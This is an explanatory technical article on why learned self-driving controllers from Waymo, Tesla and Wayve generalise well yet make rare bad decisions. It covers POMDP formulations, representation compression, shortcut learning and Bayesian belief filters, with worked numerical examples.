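# Why learned driving controllers generalise and still make rare bad decisions

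## What a learned driving controller is and what it has to do

A learned driving controller is a computer system that turns a car's sensor data into steering and speed commands. Engineers fit most of this mapping to recorded or simulated examples of driving and write little of it by hand. Three companies deploy these controllers in different ways. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving for its own cars and operates a smaller robotaxi service in Texas. Wayve, a London company that grew out of doctoral research at the University of Cambridge in 2017, supplies its controller to carmakers. Its first public rides began in London in September 2026, according to Futurum's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads* (2026), and still run under human supervision.

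The older method divided driving into parts such as perception, mapping, planning and control, and engineers built each part largely by hand. Waymo's early cars, for example, had one model for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green. Hand-written rules handle trade-offs badly. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2026), gives the example of a giant puddle on a two-way road. A car should normally keep out of the oncoming lane, but a sensible driver would use it to go round the puddle if the view was long and clear and no traffic was coming. A programmer would have to put numbers on how bad the puddle must be and how clear the view, and do the same for thousands of similar judgments. A learned controller picks up the trade-off from examples of drivers making it.

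### One decision, from sensors to steering

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h along a residential street. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb ahead, a cyclist is riding towards the car on the other side, and a child is standing behind the van, hidden from all the car's sensors.

A learned driving controller takes in data from cameras and, on some cars, from radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. The data from one moment is called the observation. A neural network compresses the observation into a representation, a much shorter internal description of the scene. The controller uses the representation to estimate, for example, that a van is stationary, that a cyclist is moving at about 15 km/h, and that someone might be about to step out. It then plans a path, a set of positions and speeds for the next few moments, and converts the start of that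 path into a steering angle and an acceleration.

The plan can be very simple. *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes an early Wayve controller that output only two straight lines, one for speed and one for steering, each giving a current value and a slope over the next second. The paper divides the network into perception, sensor-fusion and control components, but calls the division "purely semantic", since one network runs from the images to the plan. The steps above are separate components in some controllers, but in others they are only an engineer's way of describing what happens between input and output.

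The cycle then repeats. Wayve's model had to run ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* (2025), and at 40 km/h a car covers a little over a metre in a tenth of a second. Each command therefore changes the next observation. If the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the van, the next image comes from 30 centimetres nearer the van. Engineers call this closed-loop driving. Open-loop testing compares a controller's output with a fixed recording, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens to stepping into a video replay, where the other traffic moves but does not react to the car. Elluswamy (2025) warned in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that a model trained on plenty of recorded driving may look excellent on recordings and still drive poorly.

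### The driving problem in mathematical form

The state is everything about the car and its surroundings that affects what happens next. On the street with the van, it includes the positions and speeds of the car, the van, the cyclist and the child, the grip of the road surface, and the cyclist's intention to turn. The observation is a noisy measurement of only part of the state. The rest is the hidden state, which here includes the child, the cyclist's intention and the grip.

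The controller cannot observe the state directly, so the best it can have is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything observed so far. It might assign 2 per cent to "someone is behind the van and about to step out" and 98 per cent to "nobody is". A ball rolling into the road would change those figures sharply. A policy is the rule that maps observations, or a belief, to an action. A street with a child behind the van and the same street without the child can produce identical observations, so even the best policy must treat them alike.

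A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, combines these pieces in one model. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and the action. The model has six main parts.

| Part | Symbol | In driving |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | All possible arrangements of the car, the road and everyone on it, hidden facts included |
| Actions | A | All combinations of steering and acceleration that the car can carry out |
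| Observations | O | Everything the sensors could deliver at one moment |
| Transition probabilities | T(s, a, s′) | The chance that the street moves from state s to state s′ after action a: the child steps out, the cyclist turns, the tyres slip |
| Observation probabilities | Z(s′, a, o) | The chance that the sensors deliver o when the state is now s′: fog, glare and the van's bulk all enter here |
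| Cost | C(s, a) | How bad it is to take action a in state s: enormous for hitting the child, small for a second's delay or a hard stop |

Write b(s) for the belief, the probability that the current state is s given all observations and actions up to now. A policy π picks the action a = π(b). The best policy is the one that minimises the expected total cost

E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γ C(s₁, a₁) + γ² C(s₂, a₂) + … ],

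where the subscripts count time steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. The expectation runs over everything uncertain, including where the child is and what the child does.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a real street, because exact methods become intractable even for modest problems and nobody can write down T, Z or C in full. The model is still a useful standard because it specifies what a good decision depends on. It also explains some actions that would otherwise look odd but are worth their cost because they improve the belief. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes the company's car edging forward at a turn with a blocked view until its cameras had a view of the road, and then completing the turn.

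### Imitation and reinforcement

Imitation learning avoids writing down a cost function by copying drivers whose choices already reflect one. Engineers collect pairs of an observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ that the driver took. They adjust the network's parameters θ to minimise the sum of L(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ) over all pairs, where L measures the distance between the network's output and the driver's action. Hawke and colleagues added a route command (turn left, turn right, go straight), because the camera image at a junction doesn't show where the passenger wants to go. They had about 30 hours of driving, mostly from eight drivers who chose their own routes through one European city. The method is cheap and produces natural driving. But the sum measures only how closely the network matches the recorded driver, not the consequences of its errors, so a two-degree steering error counts the same on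 an empty road as beside a van.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the consequences of its own actions. The policy acts and receives a reward or a penalty for the result, and the training software adjusts it towards actions that bring more reward. The reward is in effect the cost C with its sign reversed. Trial and error on public streets would injure people, so this training happens mostly in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in which a simulator supplies the traffic and a second model, the Critic, grades the driving. Waymo (2026) reports billions of miles of this simulated driving. Tesla trains its simulator on the same recordings as its policy. The policy takes in the scene and produces an action, while the simulator takes in the past scene and an action and produces the next scene, so alternating the two creates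 a closed loop without driving on a road. The reward and the simulator limit how good the policy can become, and it cannot learn from a hazard that the simulator never produces.

### How current systems are built

Waymo's controller has three main learned components. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a list of objects along with learned numerical descriptions of them. A vision-language model, which is a network trained on both images and text, handles rare scenes in which what is happening matters more than where things are. Waymo built it with Google's Gemini model and tuned it on driving data. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire, and the car should take another route or turn round even if the lanes are clear. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory. *ML at Waymo*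 (Tsui, 2026) shows the same three parts and includes the vehicle's own history among the inputs. The full-size networks are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

Waymo described the same design in August 2026. Waymo says the vision-language model is too slow and spatially imprecise for real-time control, so it provides hints while the faster path does the moment-to-moment driving. Detailed maps are another input. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo calls this layer a hard backstop but says it is also based on AI, so it may make rare errors too.

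Tesla describes something closer to a single network, which takes in camera video, navigation data, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration values. Tesla (2026) calls this "end-to-end pixels-to-actuation". The network does not have to list vehicles and kerbs before it acts, but it can produce such lists as extra outputs, along with explanations in plain language. Engineers use these to trace a wrong action back to a misread scene. Two computers in each car run copies of the network and cross-check each other, which guards against a hardware fault but would not catch a misjudgment that both copies make. On a 2026 earnings call, in the transcript carried by Equibles, Tesla announced "a complete overhaul of the software architecture" for version 15, due by early 2027.

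Wayve also replaces the old chain of parts with one network. An interviewer summarised the system as sensors in, motion out and a gigantic neural net between. Kendall agreed, but only "at a very simple level", because the company cannot just add data and hope that errors disappear. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but reports finding no published details of how it works. Shirouzu's July 2026 Reuters report, *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, still describes end-to-end learning as the core of the system.

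The term "end-to-end" causes confusion because it can describe either a way of training or a system design. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo uses it for training in which the error in the final output passes back through every component and adjusts them all together. Waymo's three-part system is end-to-end in this sense, so its encoder learns to keep the details of an object that help the decoder drive. Waymo rejects the "pure" version, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering without an independent check. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale.

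These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and each suits the company that gave it. Axios observes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the firm with the longest record, and Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down their modular parts because investors like a radical story. No outsider has compared the architectures on the same roads with the same sensors. On the published evidence, they differ less than the companies' argument suggests, because all three use data to learn the mapping from sensor input to trajectory. A more informative difference for rare failures is what checks, if any, each system applies to a proposed trajectory before the car follows it, and Waymo has published more about this than the others.

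### Why the controller must generalise

A driving controller generalises when it acts well in a situation that its training data do not contain. Kendall's example, from a single day's drive, was a road worker who was unrolling something like a carpet in front of a pedestrian crossing but did not want to step out. Controllers need to generalise in ordinary driving too, not just in unusual cases like this one.

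Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the number of possible states is infinite and the chance of an exact repeat is practically nil. Even rounding them leaves far too many states to record. If each nearby road user can be in one of 1,000 places at one of 10 speeds, it has 10,000 possible states, and ten road users have 10⁴⁰ combinations. A fleet that recorded ten decisions a second for a billion hours would have fewer than 4 × 10¹³ examples. Most of the combinations will never occur, but the gap is so wide that excluding them hardly helps. As Kendall remarks, a controller with unlimited data could be little more than a lookup table, but nobody will ever have that much data.

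A fitted network avoids this problem because it returns an action for any observation, including new ones, and tends to return similar actions for inputs it represents as similar. A van 1.93 metres from the car's path calls for nearly the same steering as one at 1.95 metres. Most novelty on a road is harmless in this way, so a modest amount of data can prepare a controller for many new situations. Hawke and colleagues tested their controllers over a total of 35 km on two routes, each about a kilometre long, that were absent from the training data. Wayve showed its system to the press in Tokyo four months after first driving there. Elluswamy says that Tesla's software first went to China with no Chinese training data.

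The last two claims rest on demonstrations that the companies chose, and the 2019 trial took place in the city where the training data came from. The results are still good evidence that learned driving carries over to new streets, but they are almost no evidence about an event that happens once in a million kilometres, because 35 km of driving or a selection of successful videos would very probably not include it. Engineers call such events the long tail, meaning a great many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Elluswamy describes the practical result as a car that drives safely for a year and then has one incident serious enough to stop a programme.

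A learned driving controller can perform very well on average and still make rare bad decisions. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have in the same areas, but some still happen. Why does a controller that handles nearly every new situation well handle a few of them badly, and can anyone eliminate those failures?

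## Deciding which sensor information to keep

Learned driving controllers make rare bad decisions partly because they compress sensor data before choosing how to steer. The sensors supply far more data than a controller can use, and training determines which details its representation keeps. A detail that almost never affects the steering is likely to be lost, even if it is the only sign of danger in some rare situation.

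### The size of the reduction

In October 2025 Elluswamy told a computer-vision workshop that thirty seconds of input to Tesla's network could come to 2 billion tokens. The network has to turn these into roughly two, the next steering and acceleration values. A token is one unit of input, such as a small patch of an image. wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reprints in translation the post in which he set out the sum. Seven cameras each deliver 36 frames a second at 5 megapixels, and a patch covers 5 × 5 pixels, so the cameras alone supply

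7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 30 / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion tokens.

Some Teslas have an eighth camera, which would bring the total to 1.7 billion. Sound adds about 1.4 million samples and the motion sensors add a few thousand readings, so "2 billion" is a generous rounding, but the order of magnitude is right. At ten decisions a second, only one three-hundredth of the window is new at each decision, which is still about 5 million tokens.

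Discarding most of the sensor information makes a controller faster and also helps it generalise from limited training data. At 10,000 states for each road user, as before, a street with 20 of them has 10⁸⁰ combinations, far more than any fleet could record. If only three of the 20 matter to the decision, the count falls to 10¹², about twice the number of frames a fleet would save in 271 million miles at an average of 20 mph and ten frames a second. Networks also tend to treat similar scenes alike, but this helps only if the scenes are similar in the respects that matter for driving.

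### When compression does no harm

Write h for everything the sensors have delivered so far and φ(h) for the representation. Compression loses nothing that matters if the best action depends only on φ(h). In symbols, there must be a rule g such that

π*(h) = g(φ(h)) for every h,

where π* is the best policy. Two streets may then share a representation only if the same action is best on both. A street with a red van and the same street with a blue van can share one. If a ball is rolling out from behind the van, the street needs a different one. Engineers call it aliasing when a controller treats two situations as the same although they call for different actions.

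Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in 8 Tokens*, express the same condition in terms of information. They prove that a sufficient representation needs at least H(a*) bits on average, where H(a*) is the entropy of the best action, a measure of how unpredictable that action is before seeing the scene. If every observation has a single best action, H(a*) bits are also enough. Two commands with 1,000 levels each need at most 20 bits, while the raw pixels in Tesla's thirty seconds of video, at 24 bits each, take about 9 × 10¹¹ bits. The proof of sufficiency uses an encoder that outputs the best action, so it shows how small an adequate representation can be but not how to find one.

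Kim and colleagues then built an encoder that reduces an image to 8 or 16 tokens, compared with 784 for an earlier encoder. In a robot navigation test, planning with the new encoder was about 40 times faster and comparably accurate. They assume that texture and lighting hardly matter to planning. That is reasonable for their robots, but on a winter road a slight sheen on the asphalt can mean ice.

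The general name for merging states in this way is state abstraction. The condition above is hard to use directly, because it refers to the best action, which nobody knows in advance. Bisimulation avoids this by comparing costs and consequences. Two states are bisimilar if every action costs the same in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to the same groups of equivalent states. Real streets almost never match exactly, so researchers use a distance in place of a yes-or-no test. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses a version for a fixed policy, which can be written as

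d(s, t) = c_R |r(s) − r(t)| + c_T W(P(s), P(t)).

Here r is the immediate reward and P is the distribution over next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The constants c_R and c_T weight the two terms, and c_T is less than 1. The definition is circular because W depends on d, but repeated calculation converges to a single answer.

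Two streets might differ only in that one has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision at the next step. If the penalty for a collision is 10 million, c_R is 1 and c_T is 0.9, the distance between them is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁷ = 9. If the designer caps the penalty at 100, the distance falls to 0.00009 and the streets look the same. Delay also reduces the distance. If a hazard is three seconds, or thirty decisions, away, its contribution is multiplied by 0.9³⁰, which leaves about 4 per cent. Bisimulation therefore keeps information about a rare danger only if the reward reflects the harm and c_T is close enough to 1 that later hazards still affect the distance.

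Training adds a further difficulty. The usual method adjusts the network until the distance between two representations matches d, averaged over pairs of states. Pairs that include the rare hazard seldom come up, so they have little effect on the average. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a well-known method, DBC, that assumes a bell-shaped distribution over next states. That assumption is a poor fit for a street where either nothing happens or a child runs out. The survey also notes that DBC's representations can explode or collapse. In a collapse, the network maps nearly all states to the same point, which is an extreme form of aliasing. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the opposite fault in a metric that compares states by their worst-case differences, which is too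 pessimistic and separates states that could safely share a representation.

### Hand-chosen and learned features

In early self-driving software, a programmer chose what to record about each object. According to Understanding AI, the record for a vehicle might have held its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues that nobody can list a sufficient set of variables for good driving, because too much of what matters is "very hard to engineer". One of Elluswamy's examples supports this. Tesla's car waited for some chickens to finish crossing the road, but when it met some geese standing still, it reversed and went round them. A record that contained only "bird", a position and a size would not have distinguished the two cases. A programmer could add a field for the birds' intentions, but only after noticing that it was missing, and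 other gaps would remain.

A learned controller describes each object with a vector, a list of numbers. End-to-end training determines what information the vector contains, and no engineer specifies what the numbers mean. A pedestrian's vector might include the positions of the head, arms and legs. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's cars use a method like this, described in one of the company's 2024 research papers, though Waymo hasn't confirmed it. Dolgov's argument is a good reason not to rely on a written list, but it doesn't show that the learned vector is complete, because training adds only what reduces error on the available examples.

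*Deep Object-Centric Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of choosing which information to give a driving policy. A detector found vehicles and pedestrians, a selector scored them, and the policy received the top five along with a coarse summary of the whole image. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a learned selector drove better than one that ranked objects by their size in the image. On real dashcam recordings, models were compared by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the human driver's actions better. With 5 per cent of the training data, the top-five model scored 2.31 and a plain network without object inputs scored 2.52. With all the data, the plain network scored 1.80 and the top-five model 2.10, because the hand-built structure that had made up for missing data now restricted the model.

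The same study also gives a reason to keep that structure. In some sample scenes from the game, a model that learned its own pixel-by-pixel attention ignored pedestrians and accelerated towards them, while the object-based model slowed down. But a limit of five objects can also cause rare failures, because if a child ranks sixth, the policy has to rely on the coarse summary alone.

Another advantage of a list of objects is that engineers can check it. They can compare the objects listed by Waymo's sensor-fusion encoder with what was on the street and count the misses, which they cannot do directly with a vector of unlabelled numbers. Waymo combines listed objects with learned descriptions, so engineers can still check the listed objects, while the learned descriptions can add information the list leaves out.

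### How much to compress

Current research controllers often compress the scene into a small number of tokens, whose contents are determined by training. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one small set of learned tokens for all cameras and all moments, without a hand-designed three-dimensional layout. *NTR* (2026) studies a similar design, in which the planner cannot access the original image patches after compression and so loses any information missing from the tokens.

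*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) measures how the amount of compression affects driving. The network turns six camera images into a bird's-eye grid of 100 × 100 cells. The researchers hid the outer strips of the grid from the planner, then merged the remaining cells into larger and larger patches. They tested the planner on a simulator benchmark of 220 short routes, each built around one difficult scenario.

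| Tokens available to the planner | Routes driven successfully | Average open-loop error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36% | 1.45 m |
| 6,000 (outer strips hidden) | 42% | 1.53 m |
| 1,500 | 48% | 1.43 m |
| 375 | 57% | 1.43 m |
| 240 | 41% | 1.73 m |

Discarding 96 per cent of the tokens raised the success rate by 21 percentage points, but discarding slightly more undid most of the gain. With the full grid, the planner gave heavy weight to scattered, distant points that were often hidden or irrelevant. The researchers suspect that it had memorised landmarks from the training routes. They did not test the landmarks separately, but hiding the outer strips only after training also raised the success rate, to 41 per cent, which is consistent with their hypothesis. The average error on recordings changed by 2 centimetres between the first row and the best one, so an engineer looking only at recordings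 would have missed the improvement.

The best of these versions fails four in ten of the benchmark's routes, so the results are weak evidence about one-in-a-million cues. A level of compression that suits common hazards may remove the signs of rare ones. *NTR* tries to counter this with an extra training task, in which the network must reconstruct hidden parts of a detailed image description from the few tokens alone. This encourages the network to preserve details that the driving examples seldom reward. But the designers direct the reconstruction towards the kinds of road element they consider important, so people still partly decide which details are kept.

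### Why training drops rare cues

The information bottleneck is a formula for the trade-off between a short representation and a useful one. Let X be the sensor data, Z the representation and Y the right action. The best Z minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y).

I(X; Z) is the number of bits about the sensor data that Z contains, I(Z; Y) is the number of bits it provides about the right action, and β sets how much accuracy is worth. Suppose a cue changes the right action from "go" to "stop" once in a million decisions, and nothing else in the scene gives this away. Even a representation that identified every such case would gain only

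10⁻⁶ × log₂(10⁶) + 0.999999 × log₂(1/0.999999) ≈ 0.00002 bits per decision.

If the cue appeared only in emergencies, including it would add equally little to I(X; Z), because I(X; Z) is an average too. But many cues that vary all the time rarely matter. Suppose the cue is which way a pedestrian is facing, and half of all pedestrians face the road. Including it adds 1 bit per decision to I(X; Z) and gains at most 0.00002 bits, so under the formula it is worth including only if β is above about 47,000.

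Ordinary imitation learning doesn't use this formula, but the same arithmetic applies. A network that gives "stop" a probability of one in a million in every situation has an average prediction error of only 0.00002 bits on this choice, so learning the cue cannot reduce that error by more than 0.00002 bits. The network also rarely gets a chance to learn the cue. Holtz and colleagues trained on 128 examples at a time, so a one-in-a-million example would appear about once every 7,800 training steps.

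Suppose the network has merged the two situations into one representation, and that in the training examples that share it, the driver went 999,999 times and stopped once. The controller has to act the same way in both situations, so it goes in both. If it is trained to predict speed by minimising the squared error, and the drivers who went were doing 40 km/h, it predicts 39.99996 km/h. A thousand times as much data of the same kind would contain a thousand stops among a billion examples and give the same prediction. The controller is right 99.9999 per cent of the time, but at ten decisions a second it makes a mistake on average once every 28 hours in such situations.

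Weighting mistakes by harm can change which policy is best. Suppose a needless stop has a penalty of 1 and a failure to stop has a penalty of K. For the merged pair, the average penalty per decision is K/1,000,000 for always going and about 1 for always stopping. If K is 10 million, always going has an average penalty of 10, so the best available policy is to stop every time. The car would then make 999,999 needless stops for every necessary one. While the two situations remain merged, the weighting only determines which mistake the car makes. Separating them would let the car avoid both mistakes.

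The weighting is more useful while the network is still learning its representation. If the training software counts the single stop about a million times, the two cases carry equal weight and the cue provides 1 bit of information per decision instead of 0.00002. Training then strongly favours telling the two situations apart, provided the cue is in the sensor data. However, someone first has to recognise the example as dangerous, a wrongly labelled example would also count a million times, and a kind of situation that nobody recorded has no example to weight.

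### Shortcuts and causal confusion

Extra information can also make a controller worse. A controller may learn to predict a driver's action from something that accompanies the action but doesn't cause it. This shortcut fails when the two stop occurring together. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known account of this problem. It describes two hypothetical networks trained on the same driving, one of which can also see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. That network learns to brake when the light is on, while the other has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

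In recordings, the brake light predicts the driver's braking very well. If the driver brakes for three seconds, that makes thirty decisions, and the light is already on for 29 of them. Only the first depends on noticing the pedestrian. On the road, the controller has to make that first decision itself, but it has learned to brake only when the light is on. Only its own braking would turn the light on, so it never brakes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces the false link to a common cause, since the hazard makes the driver brake, which turns on the light.

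The dashboard example is an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks, a car on a hill and a hopping robot, and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one network in each pair the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the games, this input was a symbol printed on the screen. Both kinds of network predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they had to act for themselves, the networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored worse.

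De Haan and colleagues cite driving results that Dequan Wang and others obtained in Grand Theft Auto V. A model that also received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than a model without them, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, but it needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. Its collision figure was also higher, at 6.5 against 3.4, though with a wide spread. Removing history altogether would be a poor remedy, because a controller needs it to judge motion and to keep track of a cyclist who has gone behind a van.

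De Haan and colleagues propose experiments to find out which inputs are true causes. They describe the scene by n separate factors and train one network to act with any subset of them switched off, which gives 2ⁿ candidate policies. They then run some of these policies and compare the rewards to work out which factors help and which mislead. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagree most. In the two control tasks, running the candidates identified the true causes within tens of trials. In Pong, the method restored the score to what the same set-up achieved without the symbol on the screen.

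The method is hard to apply to real driving. It depends on splitting the scene into separate factors, and results worsened when the researchers deliberately mixed those factors. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. Testing the candidate policies means letting some of them act on false causes, which for a car has to happen in a simulator. De Haan and colleagues say they validated the solution only in simpler, synthetic settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) takes a narrower approach. It assumes that the misleading cue is the previous action and trains the controller not to copy it, using only recordings. This is more practical, but it helps only with the shortcut its designers have identified.

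### Testing what a controller uses and ignores

The simplest way to test whether a planner relies on an input is to remove it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that planners can reach competitive scores using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions. A good score on a benchmark where this is possible does not show that a planner uses what its sensors detect on the road. The same paper considers it unclear whether the recent gains from vision-language models come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts through language. *CausalVAD* (2026) corrupts the car's speed reading and reports that planning error "skyrockets" when the speed is missing. This test shows that the planner depends on the speed reading, but not whether that dependence is a fault, because a good driver also needs to know the car's speed.

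*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer test, which deletes one object at a time from a planner's internal description and measures how far the planned path moves. It compares this movement with a physical estimate of whether the object could affect the car, based on the object's type, its overlap with the car's path and the time to a possible collision. A large movement for a physically irrelevant object indicates a shortcut. When the test was applied to SparseDrive, a published planner, on recorded street scenes, relevant road users influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones on average. In some frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one did. Suppressing those irrelevant objects changed the usual error score on recordings by less than 10 centimetres, so that score would not have revealed the problem.

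The physical estimate is a hand-chosen rule with gaps. A child standing still on the pavement is outside the car's path and has no time to collision, so the rule can rate the child as no more relevant than a building. A planner that slows down for the child would appear to be making an error. Guo and colleagues' correction, which masks such objects while the car drives, could then remove a sensible precaution. The estimate also relies on the planner's own detections, so it cannot rate a pedestrian whom the planner missed.

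Deletion also fails in the common case where two pedestrians are in the road. Removing either one leaves the car stopped for the other, so both appear irrelevant. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) instead starts from an empty road, adds each object alone and records how the plan changes, so both pedestrians count as relevant. However, this method misses effects that arise only from combinations of objects. A ball on an empty road calls for little more than steering round it, but a ball beside a parked van suggests that a child may be nearby.

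Engineers can also find out what a controller ignores by changing one detail that should change the decision, such as turning a pedestrian to face the road, and checking whether the plan changes. If it doesn't change in a case where a careful driver would slow down, that is direct evidence of aliasing. But Dolgov's argument about variables applies to these tests too, because engineers can vary only the details they think of. Tests that vary only vans, pedestrians and brake lights will not reveal that a controller ignores the sheen of ice.

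## Estimating what the sensors cannot show

Some facts that determine the right action never reach the sensors, so even a representation that kept every pixel would lack them. A controller has to estimate them from what it observes and from how similar situations usually turn out.

| Hidden fact | What the sensors may pick up | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A person behind a parked van | Feet under the van, a moving shadow | A view from further along the street |
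| Another driver's intention | Position, speed, an indicator | The next second or two of that driver's steering |
| Grip of the road | Air temperature, a sheen on the asphalt | How the tyres respond to light braking |
| Depth of standing water | The surface and its edges | The height of the road underneath, from a map made in dry weather |
| Meaning of a gesture | The movement of an arm | Who is waving, and at whom |
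| A fault in the car itself | Small disagreements between sensors | A self-test or an inspection |

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 30 per cent of road users at any moment were fully unobservable, meaning that they returned no lidar or radar signal. The figure comes from nuScenes, a research collection of 1,000 recorded street scenes.

A car can also detect a hazard without detecting how dangerous it is. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected potentially impassable water and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo does not say whether the software misjudged the depth or accepted the risk. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, which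 makes estimating the depth less important. It was still developing a final remedy in May 2026.

### The Bayes filter

The standard method for keeping a belief up to date is the Bayes filter, which repeats two steps. The predict step moves the belief forward in time, using the transition probabilities T:

b̄(s′) = Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summed over all states s.

The update step then multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the chance that this state would produce the new observation o:

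b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / k,

where k is the sum of the top line over all states and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the same rule for continuous states. They also restate a standard result, that the belief contains everything in the history that an optimal policy needs.

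Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind one parked van in 1,000. If someone is there, the camera catches a glimpse of feet under the van with probability 0.8. If nobody is there, a shadow or a plastic bag produces a false glimpse with probability 0.01. Over a million vans, the update step amounts to this count:

| | Someone there | Nobody there | Probability that someone is there |
|---|---|---|---|
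| Glimpse | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| No glimpse | 200 | 989,010 | 0.02% |

One glimpse raises the probability from 0.1 to 7.4 per cent. It stays low despite the detector's accuracy because empty vans are so common that their false glimpses outnumber the true ones by about twelve to one. Each independent glimpse multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.01 = 80, so a second one raises them from 80:999 to 6,400:999, a probability of 86.5 per cent.

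If the camera glimpses no one, the probability that a van hides a person falls to about 1 in 5,000. That estimate is correct given the evidence, but 200 of every million vans still hide a person the camera has missed. The filter assigns those 200 vans the same probability as the 989,010 that hide no one, so the car must pass them all at the same speed.

The predict step matters if the car waits. Suppose that in the next second a person behind the van has a 10 per cent chance of walking away, and that if the space is empty, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone, perhaps the van's driver, steps into it. The probability that someone is there then rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 3,500 before the next image arrives. Evidence that a place is empty becomes less informative as it ages, at a rate determined by T.

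### Kalman and particle filters

Nobody can sum over every possible state of a street, so engineers use approximations. A Kalman filter assumes that the next state and the sensor readings are each a linear function of the current state plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. If the starting belief is Gaussian, every later belief is too, so the filter needs to store only a mean and a covariance, which describes the spread. This works well for the position and speed of a cyclist in plain view, but badly if the cyclist might either turn left or go straight on, because a single Gaussian puts its peak between the two paths, where the cyclist is unlikely to be.

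A particle filter represents the belief as a collection of complete guesses, called particles. The predict step moves each particle at random according to T. The update step weights each particle by how well it fits the observation, then redraws the collection in proportion to the weights. The filter can represent a belief of any shape, provided enough particles are in the places that matter. If one van in 1,000 has a person behind it and the filter uses 1,000 particles, there is a 37 per cent chance that no particle includes the person. Then no number of glimpses can bring the possibility back, because there is no particle with the person in it whose weight could increase.

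Designers can avoid this by placing particles in dangerous spots and giving them smaller weights to compensate. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, use a particle filter for pedestrians hidden behind obstacles. They inject new hypotheses and use a rule to reset the belief, so that the filter can represent several possible intentions. They report significantly fewer collisions than reactive, rule-based and reinforcement-learning controllers, but only in simulation.

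### When several frames are one piece of evidence

The figure of 86.5 per cent is correct only if the two glimpses are independent, and successive video frames rarely are. If a plastic bag under the van looked like a foot in one frame, it will very probably look like one a tenth of a second later. Suppose that the probability of a second glimpse after the first is 0.95 if someone is there and 0.9 if nobody is. The second glimpse then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, and the probability rises only from 7.4 to 7.8 per cent. A filter that treats the frames as independent would therefore give a probability more than ten times too high.

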